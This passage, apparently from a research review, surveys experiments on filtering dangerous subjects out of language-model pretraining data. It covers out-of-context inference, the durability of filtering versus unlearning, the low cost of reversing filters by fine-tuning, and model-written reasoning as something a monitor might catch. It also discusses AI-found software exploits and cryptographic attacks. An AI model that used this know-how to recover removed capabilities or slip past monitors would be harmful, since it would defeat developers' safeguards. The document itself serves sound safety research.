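These limits do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a user can let the model reason in writing. They matter more for a model that pursues a harmful goal on its own. A model that cannot combine many facts silently has to write down some of its reasoning, where a monitor might catch it. Balesni and colleagues studied the question mainly for this reason. They warn against taking reassurance from these results, since small changes to the experiment let models succeed where they had failed.

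### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover facts filtered out of its training data from hints in the remaining documents. They used five tasks, all involving harmless facts. The training data never stated the answers, and the models had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What the training examples contained | Example of what the model had to infer |
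|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities | City 50337 is Paris |
| Coins | Results of individual coin flips | The coin lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function divides by 3 and rounds down |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | One function subtracts 1 and the other multiplies by 3 |
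| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The first hidden value is 1 |

In the Locations task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each of five cities, identified only by code numbers. The cities named in the examples were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not get the answer from a near neighbour. When asked which city a code number stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about food eaten in the hidden city, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

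The Coins task shows how much scattered evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models rarely gave the right figure with much confidence, but 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models distinguished the coins in the probabilities they gave to the two figures.

The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model, GPT-3.5, and for complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 could describe a function that adds 14 but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It did poorly on the mixture of functions, though better than chance. When it had to combine two functions it had inferred, it did only slightly better than chance, even after practising such combinations with other functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it, which suggests the ability grows with scale.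 Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. Newer models have long since replaced those, so that judgement may no longer hold.

The experiment differs from the situation of a filtered model in two ways. The researchers trained the models on thousands of similar examples about each hidden fact and little else, whereas in real training data the clues would be scattered among unrelated documents. More importantly, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so it only had to infer that a code number referred to that city. A model trained on data that never mentioned a dangerous substance would have no such knowledge to connect the clues to.

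### What the model learns from the clues

Later work suggests this prior knowledge is essential. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the location and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights in a single layer. These extra weights pushed the model's activations in nearly the same direction on almost any text, even an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

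They then discarded the extra weights and trained a single direction to add to the model's activations wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well. They hypothesize that the model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo, and that training steers the code name towards that representation, so the model can use everything it has learned about Tokyo. If so, the model does much less reasoning than its answers suggest.

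The explanation is incomplete. The learned directions varied between training runs and looked little like the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code name, which was the most obvious candidate. The explanation also remains untested on a further task, reporting a hidden trigger in the model's own behaviour, because every training method failed on it. Training extra weights in every layer, a more usual method, produced almost no inference on the location and function tasks. Whether a model connects scattered clues may therefore depend on training details that a developer would not think to check.

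*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could use facts from its training to explain something new. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, such as seeing a wet lawn and concluding that it rained. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

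GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin from German replies, but it mostly failed to identify itself as the other two chatbots. Replies full of words that begin with vowels made it less likely to give the correct name, Axolotl. It described the behaviour better than it named the chatbot, so it had detected the pattern but failed to recall which description matched. This resembles the retrieval failures in the fortress experiments. A user could probably get around this failure by listing the possible explanations and asking the model to choose.

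### How far each case weakens (B)

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a real dangerous subject. Learning from harmless chemistry recovered about 40% of a capability gap on harmful chemistry, while more distant science and engineering helped much less. This suggests that the harmless parts of a field matter far more than general scientific skill, but it does not show how much of the gain came from composition, inference or ordinary near transfer.

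Composition seriously weakens (B) when each of the specifics a task requires is harmless on its own. A filter for dangerous documents would leave every piece in place, and models that can reason in writing are getting better at joining them. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove at least one piece that the task requires and that is hard to find elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues' Countdown result supports this approach, since skill at joining steps was useless without the basic skills. But harmless tasks may also require the piece that is removed.

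The length of a dangerous project offers some further protection, because errors accumulate when a model works through, say, 30 steps alone. How much protection depends on the user. A knowledgeable user can ask for one step at a time, check each result and decide how the parts fit together, so the model needs only the separate skills. A novice who cannot tell a good intermediate result from a bad one gets much less help from the model.

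Inference weakens (B) less, at least on this evidence. In the successful cases, the model had many consistent clues and could express the missing fact with concepts it already had. GPT-3.5 could infer that a function added 883, for example, because it already understood addition. A model is most likely to recover a missing detail when the detail has a familiar form, such as a number in a simple formula, and many of the remaining documents depend on it. An unusual procedure that few documents hint at should be much harder to recover.

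The main reason for caution is that these inference experiments did not let models reason in writing about the clues from their training. A strong model might recall several relevant facts, write them down and calculate a missing value from general principles. Combining inference with composition in this way could succeed where an immediate answer fails. Experiments on immediate answers can therefore show that filtering leaves a gap, but not how large it is.

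## What models lack when a subject is filtered from their training data

Developers who remove a subject from the training data hope that the model will be unable to supply facts about it. Researchers have tested this by training models from scratch, some on all the data and some with a subject removed, and comparing the facts they can supply. These experiments bear directly on (B) and also show how much of a missing subject a model can infer from related subjects.

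### A model that never read about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. To keep some of the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, they filtered the training data in two stages. The first stage passed any document with fewer than two terms from a technical list, which was about 92% of the total. Among the rest, a small classifier separated documents about dangerous biology from those that only mentioned a pathogen in passing. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

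O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter deleted every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part with more technical text. Their weak filter used the classifier in the final part and removed only 5.0% of the documents there. Both filters must have discarded a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the classifier, when set to catch 98% of the dangerous documents, is wrong about more than half of those it flags.

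O'Brien and colleagues took their test questions from a public benchmark on what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. On this test the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model but did not fall all the way to the level of guessing. Filtering caused no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

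O'Brien and colleagues then ran an open-book test. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and they gave the filtered models each question with its abstract. The models did well, so they had lacked the facts and not the ability to use them. But the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. The test shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in an abstract, which is much less than an expert could do with it.

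O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can look something up, so can the person using it, and the model may then add little. That is reassuring about a single fact, but less so about a task that needs facts from dozens of papers a novice could not follow.

The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations when the model reads dangerous text. This made filtered models worse at the open-book test, but no combination of defences worked when they both retrained the model on the subject and supplied the abstract.

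### What the test scores measure

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite technical documents about the subject with incorrect information, and they added the results to the final part of training. One set contained errors that a layperson would miss, and the other changed the text radically and filled it with high-school cell biology. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions, though the researchers had expected them to make the models harder to retrain.

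They suspect that the models learned to exploit the test. Text in a biological style may have made the vocabulary familiar enough for a model to pick the option that sounded right. They also think the documents failed to teach a coherent false picture because the language model had falsified each one separately.

Another explanation, which the paper did not test, is that a document with false details can still have an accurate structure. For example, it may name the wrong gene but be right that genes of that kind affect how a virus spreads. If that structure helped the models, then text that has the right structure but lacks the correct details can improve performance on a subject. The multiple-choice questions cannot show whether the models benefited from this structure or from test-taking tricks.

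Low scores can mislead too, if the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran an experiment at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on four-option questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25%:

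(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The calculation is fair, and scores on ordinary science, code and prose did not fall significantly. But a model that scores less than nine points above chance has little knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

The same study shows that choosing a filter is hard. One classifier did best at sorting documents that language models had written for the purpose. But when the Anthropic team added it to their filter for real training data, the model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The team thinks this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

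### How much medicine a filtered model lacks

A score near chance shows that a model knows little, but not how little. Rathi and Radford therefore measured how well their models predicted medical text, and converted the result into computing power. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, removing medicine from the training data and keeping biology. Their measure is the effective compute slowdown:

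slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with blanks gave a slowdown of more than 7,000. An ordinary model could have matched it on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with

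1.8 billion / 84 ≈ 21 million weights.

Deleting whole documents gave a roughly 30-fold slowdown. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so that model was equivalent to an ordinary one with about 330 million weights, which is a much smaller loss.

The 7,000 is best read as "very large" rather than as a precise figure, because Rathi and Radford must have extended the trend beyond their data. By the same rule, the largest model they trained used only about 870 times as much computing as the smallest. The measure also exaggerates the effect of blanking out words, because a model that has never had to produce the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability, whatever else it has learned about medicine.

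For this reason they also gave the largest models medical exams and everyday health questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of exam questions. Another language model judged the written answers, and those from models trained with token filtering were about ten times less likely to be correct. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models used medical words when the question contained them, but almost never used them correctly.

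How much a model loses also depends on the subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses a related measure, the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the filtered model does. A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect, and 0 means that the filtered model learned nothing about the subject. A model trained on children's stories, with those about deadlines removed, still scored 0.65 on deadline stories, equivalent to a slowdown of about 1.5.

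The reason is probably that stories about deadlines use the same words and plots as other stories, while medicine has thousands of terms and facts that appear almost nowhere else. If so, filtering removes only what is unique to the deleted documents. That is close to what the safety proposal needs, but it also means that a model would keep most of what it needs for any dangerous task that resembles a harmless one.

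Roland and colleagues also tested filtering out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Rathi and Radford found the same with medicine.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject can widen even as the filtered model improves, as long as the unfiltered model improves faster. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that filtering will protect frontier models better. The risk of misuse depends on what the filtered model can do, so a developer should track its ability on that subject as well as the gap.

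### Whether neighbouring subjects fill the gap

Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all their knowledge of biology, but it did not make up for the medicine filtered from their training data. A doctor who forgot every clinical fact could presumably work some of them out from physiology, but a model with 1.8 billion weights did not. This is good evidence for (B) at that size. Shilov and colleagues found something similar when they filtered biology out of the Wikipedia text used to train a model with 254 million weights. The filtered model needed 85 million tokens of further training on biology to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 92 million when they had also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences, so keeping those neighbouring subjects saved only about 7 million tokens.

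Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, much as some text models fill in missing words. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They then tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

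From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered models by 0.071. Both improved by about 0.23 on other proteins. Harmless data therefore gave the filtered models about a third of the unfiltered models' improvement on viral proteins. The gap between the two on these proteins widened here, even though the filtered models got better at the subject their developers had tried to remove.

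When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some virus families out of the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. This suggests that the models learned about each family largely from its own data. But most of the decline was in one family, the retroviruses, where the unfiltered models had performed best. The unfiltered models already performed poorly on several other families, so filtering could not make them much worse.

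Further training on harmless data also helped. The researchers trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.091. Kaunismaa and colleagues similarly found that harmless chemistry recovered about 40% of a gap in harmful chemistry.

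None of the filtered language models could reason at length before answering. O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to hold a conversation, and Rathi and Radford's were far too small to reason well. So these experiments, like those on inferring missing facts, show little about what a capable model could work out by reasoning in writing. This limitation matters less for facts that nobody could derive, such as the result of a particular experiment.

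Rathi and Radford say filtering might become less effective again in very large models, which might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses or from a few examples in the prompt. They think filtering would still help, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the dangerous subject at length in writing, giving a monitor more chances to notice. Such monitoring works only when the developer runs the model, not when someone has downloaded it.

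### Never learning a subject and unlearning it later

A model that never learned a subject can have the same test score as one that learned it and was then trained to forget it. Further training on unrelated text shows the difference. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions did not change, but the scores of models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered. The Wikipedia text could not have taught those models the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

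Training the filtered model on the removed subject is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report that filtering resisted more than ten times as much training as methods applied to finished models. Other studies measure how many tokens on the subject a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used this measure to compare filtering with suppression. In suppression, the developer trains on filtered text but occasionally adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. The target subject was medicine, and the largest model had about 1 billion weights.

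| Method | Medicine, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens (on a filtered model) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 85–92 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | – |
| Confining the subject to removable weights | – | 92 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | – |

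In the first column, Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered data, which is the only reason unlearning looks better than filtering there. In the second column, unlearning alone lasted about a seventh as long as filtering. Rathi and Radford also found unlearning less durable. The model they trained with medical tokens blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as their unlearned model, though the one trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

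The two columns differ by a factor of several hundred for document filtering, so the number of tokens depends on more than the method. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages and tested on medical papers. Even their unfiltered model had little practice with the style of medical papers, and a filtered model could catch up partly by learning that style. The figures are most useful for comparing methods within one study.

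Suppression is promising, but so far it only delays relearning. It multiplied the training needed to relearn by 20, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small. On medical questions, as opposed to medical papers, the suppressed model did no better than the token-filtered one by the end of retraining.

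The comparison also explains why a 7,000-fold slowdown offers less protection than it seems to. The slowdown measures how poorly the model predicts medical text when the developer releases it, not how much more training it would take to teach the model medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a token-filtered model caught up on medical papers after training on about 0.001% as many tokens as in pretraining. A model that has already learned English, biology and how scientific papers work has much less left to learn than one trained from scratch.

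Shilov and colleagues train the model on documents about the dangerous subject but let those documents change only a small part of the network, which they delete after training. Unlike with filtering, the developer need not find every document, because once that part specialises in the subject, unlabelled documents about it mostly change that part too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, filtering lost much of its effect when even a little of the Spanish was left unlabelled, while the new method lost effectiveness more slowly. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

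Roland and colleagues use a separate removable module for each subject, so that a developer can give a virologist a model with the virology module and everyone else a model without it. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that are already trained, which is useful because most developers cannot afford to train a new one from scratch. They add new components to the network, train it so that the hazardous knowledge moves into them, and then remove them. A light round of unlearning removes some of what remains. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on questions about dangerous biology.

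| Qwen3.5 after | Score when treated | Score after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The best rival unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Moving the knowledge and cutting it out | 32.4% | 42.8% |

This makes the distinction between never learning a subject and unlearning it less clear. A model can learn something and lose it fairly durably if the developer removes the weights that hold it. But the fine-tuning did not target the removed subject, so the result does not show how well the removal would hold against someone who had the relevant documents.

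The computing is cheap for someone who has those documents. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model for less than $80, and they estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting that text to be the main obstacle. Experts spent more than $200,000 making the benchmarks that supplied their questions and documents, and those documents are fairly harmless. Collecting the data is hardly an obstacle for proteins, because most of the sequences are public.

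### Why filtering works less well for toxicity

Filtering has a weaker record with offensive or generally harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that produced harmful answers in 8.4% of attempts to elicit them, compared with 38.8% before the changes. But that model was also trained on rewritten web pages, examples of refusals and labels marking harmful passages. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They add that two teams found filtered models sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

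O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference is between knowledge and propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. The temperature at which a reaction works is precise, appears in few documents and is hard to guess, so deleting those documents removes it. Being rude takes no special information, since a model that has never read an insult still knows the words for one and has read about cruel people. It may also find insults harder to avoid because it has never learned to recognise them.

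Rathi and Radford's results support this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not start refusing ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to distinguish words it had been trained on from words it had not. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words in unpleasant combinations, so a model trained without toxic text gets no such signal.

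The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make them answer questions about one and refuse those about the other.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. They also warn that developers cannot easily ensure they have removed all the harmful material from large training datasets.

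This supports a proposal to remove dangerous details, which are precise knowledge. But some abilities fit neither category. Finding the fault in a failed procedure is a skill rather than a fact, and a model can learn it from thousands of harmless documents. Deleting the dangerous documents would hardly affect that skill, and the same may be true of much of what makes a good hacker.

### Rewriting dangerous text in the abstract

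Every experiment so far has deleted dangerous text, falsified it or isolated what the model learned from it. No published experiment appears to have rewritten dangerous text, or a harmless stand-in such as medical text, in abstract terms and then trained a model on the result.

*Safety Pretraining* comes closest, with about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, but the rewriting keeps the facts. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the photograph to a child. A chemical procedure rewritten this way might keep its details and gain a warning. Cohen and colleagues removed names, but only from ordinary documents.

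Rathi and Radford's experiment blanked out tokens but kept the text around them, so it gives some idea of what a model can learn from text with the details removed. Their models learned almost no usable medicine from what remained. But their classifier removed whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", including the actions and relations that make up a schema. A careful abstract version would keep a sentence such as "put a narrow tube into the channel to drain it", and a model could learn much more from it.

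Researchers could test this by training three models from scratch: one on everything, one without medicine, and one with abstract versions of the medical documents in place of the originals. A closed-book exam would probably show little difference between the last two, since most of its questions would require specifics that neither has read. The *Deep Ignorance* open-book questions would not separate them either, because the abstract supplied with each question contains the answer. The test would have to supply the facts and require the model to work out how to use them, for example by providing a patient's results and a table of doses and asking for a treatment plan. If the model trained on the abstract versions did much better, then rewriting would leave more harmful competence than deletion does, and a developer would have to weigh that against any usefulness the rewritten documents add.

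## Dangerous tasks limited by facts and dangerous tasks limited by skill

How much a developer gains by removing specifics from a model's training data depends on what a person attempting the task lacks. Some tasks are hard even for clever people because they require a few exact facts, or hands-on know-how, that reasoning alone doesn't supply. For example, a brilliant physicist who doesn't know what dose of radiation healthy tissue survives is unlikely to cure a patient's tumour. Other tasks are hard even for people who have all the facts, just as someone can know all the rules of chess and still play it badly.

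A task is fact-limited if a capable person would mostly fail for lack of specifics. It is skill-limited if someone with all the specifics would mostly fail for lack of general ability, such as reasoning, planning or programming. Hands-on know-how counts as specifics here, because it belongs to particular materials and equipment. (B) can protect a fact-limited task but does little for a skill-limited one, because there is hardly anything to withhold. The developer then still has to hope that general reasoning won't transfer.

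### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and all of them must succeed. Seven need only general skill, and the model gets each right 95% of the time. Each of the other three needs a fact that the model never learned, which it guesses correctly one time in ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is:

0.95⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.698 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0007

If someone supplies the three facts, so that those steps also succeed 95% of the time, the overall chance of success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That is more than 800 times the chance without the facts.

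Now suppose nobody supplies the facts, but the model can check each guess and try up to 20 times. The chance of finding any one fact is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, and the chance of finishing is:

0.95⁷ × 0.88³ ≈ 0.47

| Situation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Facts missing, one guess at each | 0.0007 |
| Facts missing, 20 attempts at the whole task, checked only at the end | 0.014 |
| Facts missing, 20 checked guesses at each | 0.47 |
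| Facts supplied | 0.60 |
| Facts supplied, but only a 50% chance at each of the seven skill steps | 0.007 |

The last row shows a task limited by skill. This weaker model still fails more than 99% of the time when given the facts, but better general ability would help it.

The second and third rows differ only in when the feedback comes. Someone who learns only at the end whether everything worked needs about 1,400 attempts on average. That takes about a day if each attempt is a program that runs for a minute, but about 27 years if each is an experiment that takes a week. A software crash also often shows which line is faulty, and the attacker can reset the program and run hundreds of copies at once. A failed experiment uses up materials and may have failed for a reason unrelated to the guess. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory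 work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

The example assumes that the steps are independent, but all three facts might be in the same document. If the model has a 10% chance of getting all three together and otherwise gets none, its chance without feedback is 7%, a hundred times the earlier figure. The example also assumes that repeated guesses are independent. A model with a firm false belief may instead make the same wrong guess 20 times. A methodical user with ten options would rule them out one by one and be certain to get through the list.

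The result depends most on the assumption that each guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Some specifics are far harder to guess. If the chance is one in a thousand, a model with 20 checked guesses finds each fact only 2% of the time, and its chance of finishing the whole task stays below one in 100,000. Easy feedback therefore makes up for missing specifics only when the model can narrow them down to a fairly short list, which general knowledge of the field helps it do.

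### Hacking

Breaking into software is limited almost entirely by skill, because the attacker can get most of the facts they need from the program itself. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

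Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also tested both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

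The model's method resembles the third row of the table. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess and tries again. For the memory errors that Carlini and colleagues focused on, a standard tool separates real flaws from imagined ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

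*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a longer attack, a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. If the steps were independent, a 30% success rate would require about 96% reliability at each. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On a well-defended network, a wrong guess could get the attacker thrown out, so learning by trial and error would be riskier there than on a private copy of the software.

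An outside review suggests the leap was narrower. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in writing exploits. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. Companies using it reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so greater spending may explain much of the rise. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined.

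A more basic objection to using Mythos Preview as evidence that general skill is enough is that the model may already have had the specifics. A model that was "not explicitly trained" for a task may still have read about it. The public web holds decades of flaw reports, patches and explanations of how exploits work, and Carlini and colleagues do not say that Anthropic removed any of this from the training data. In the ten-step example, the three facts may already have been at 0.95 while the other seven steps improved. Mythos Preview would then show how much general skill adds when a model already has the specifics, not whether it can succeed without them.

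Anthropic's tests address part of this objection. The researchers focused on undiscovered flaws because they could not easily tell discovery from memory with known ones. This rules out recall of the particular flaw, but not of the techniques for exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which the technique may also have been new. Mythos Preview built an unusually reliable exploit for a known flaw in a browser component. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had privately discussed the same plan with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique. This is a single case, and the model presumably assembled the technique from better-known parts.

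Training a strong model on ordinary code but no security writing would settle the question. The filtered models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* were much too small for this. Filtering would probably delay such a model more than stop it, because debugging ordinary programs teaches a great deal about how programs fail, and the model can read the target's source code.

### Cryptography

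Cryptography is an even clearer example than hacking of a task limited by skill. Designers publish their encryption methods in full so that others can look for weaknesses, and the scarce resource is mathematical ability rather than information. A filter can remove known attacks from the training data, but not attacks that nobody has found.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a version of the widely used cipher AES with some of its rounds of scrambling removed, and on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Neither result affected a system in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the HAWK attack in about 60 hours, and that the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for HAWK's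 smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. According to CyberScoop, the model found the mathematical shortcut behind the attack while working with a human researcher.

Feedback was cheap here too, since anyone can generate a fresh HAWK key and see whether the attack recovers it.

The results that followed in November concern lattice cryptography, a more important family of methods. It relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it underlies several of the standards meant to replace encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. The attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the computation it needs grows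 much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The reviewers expect improvements soon, but do not know whether these will reduce the computation a real attack needs. They also find that other results in the same collection strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure the attack exploits. They recommend continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. Chowdhary's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency and several large technology companies also urged a fast move to encryption designed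 to resist quantum computers.

No one can use these results to read anyone's messages today, but they show that models can now make discoveries in a field where the dangerous knowledge did not yet exist, so a developer could not have kept it out of the training data. The models had surely been trained on the cryptographic literature, and removing it might have slowed them. But removing it would also have taken out much ordinary mathematics and made the models useless to the people who repair weak encryption.

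### Biology and the novice in the laboratory

Withholding specifics from a model's training data should work best in laboratory biology, because the work requires exact facts and hands-on skill, and feedback is slow. Researchers have tested part of this by measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than with the internet alone. They used models whose training data had not been filtered, so the studies show what limits novices even when the model was trained on material about the subject.

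Models give novices a large uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions and design problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The critical article *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

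The uplift nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks and an equipped laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with some safeguards switched off. The rest had only the internet.

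| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants with models got further through the steps of most tasks. The combined estimate was about a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

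Experts and experienced forecasters had expected models to help more, predicting that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would finish. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. One of the trial's co-authors adds in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

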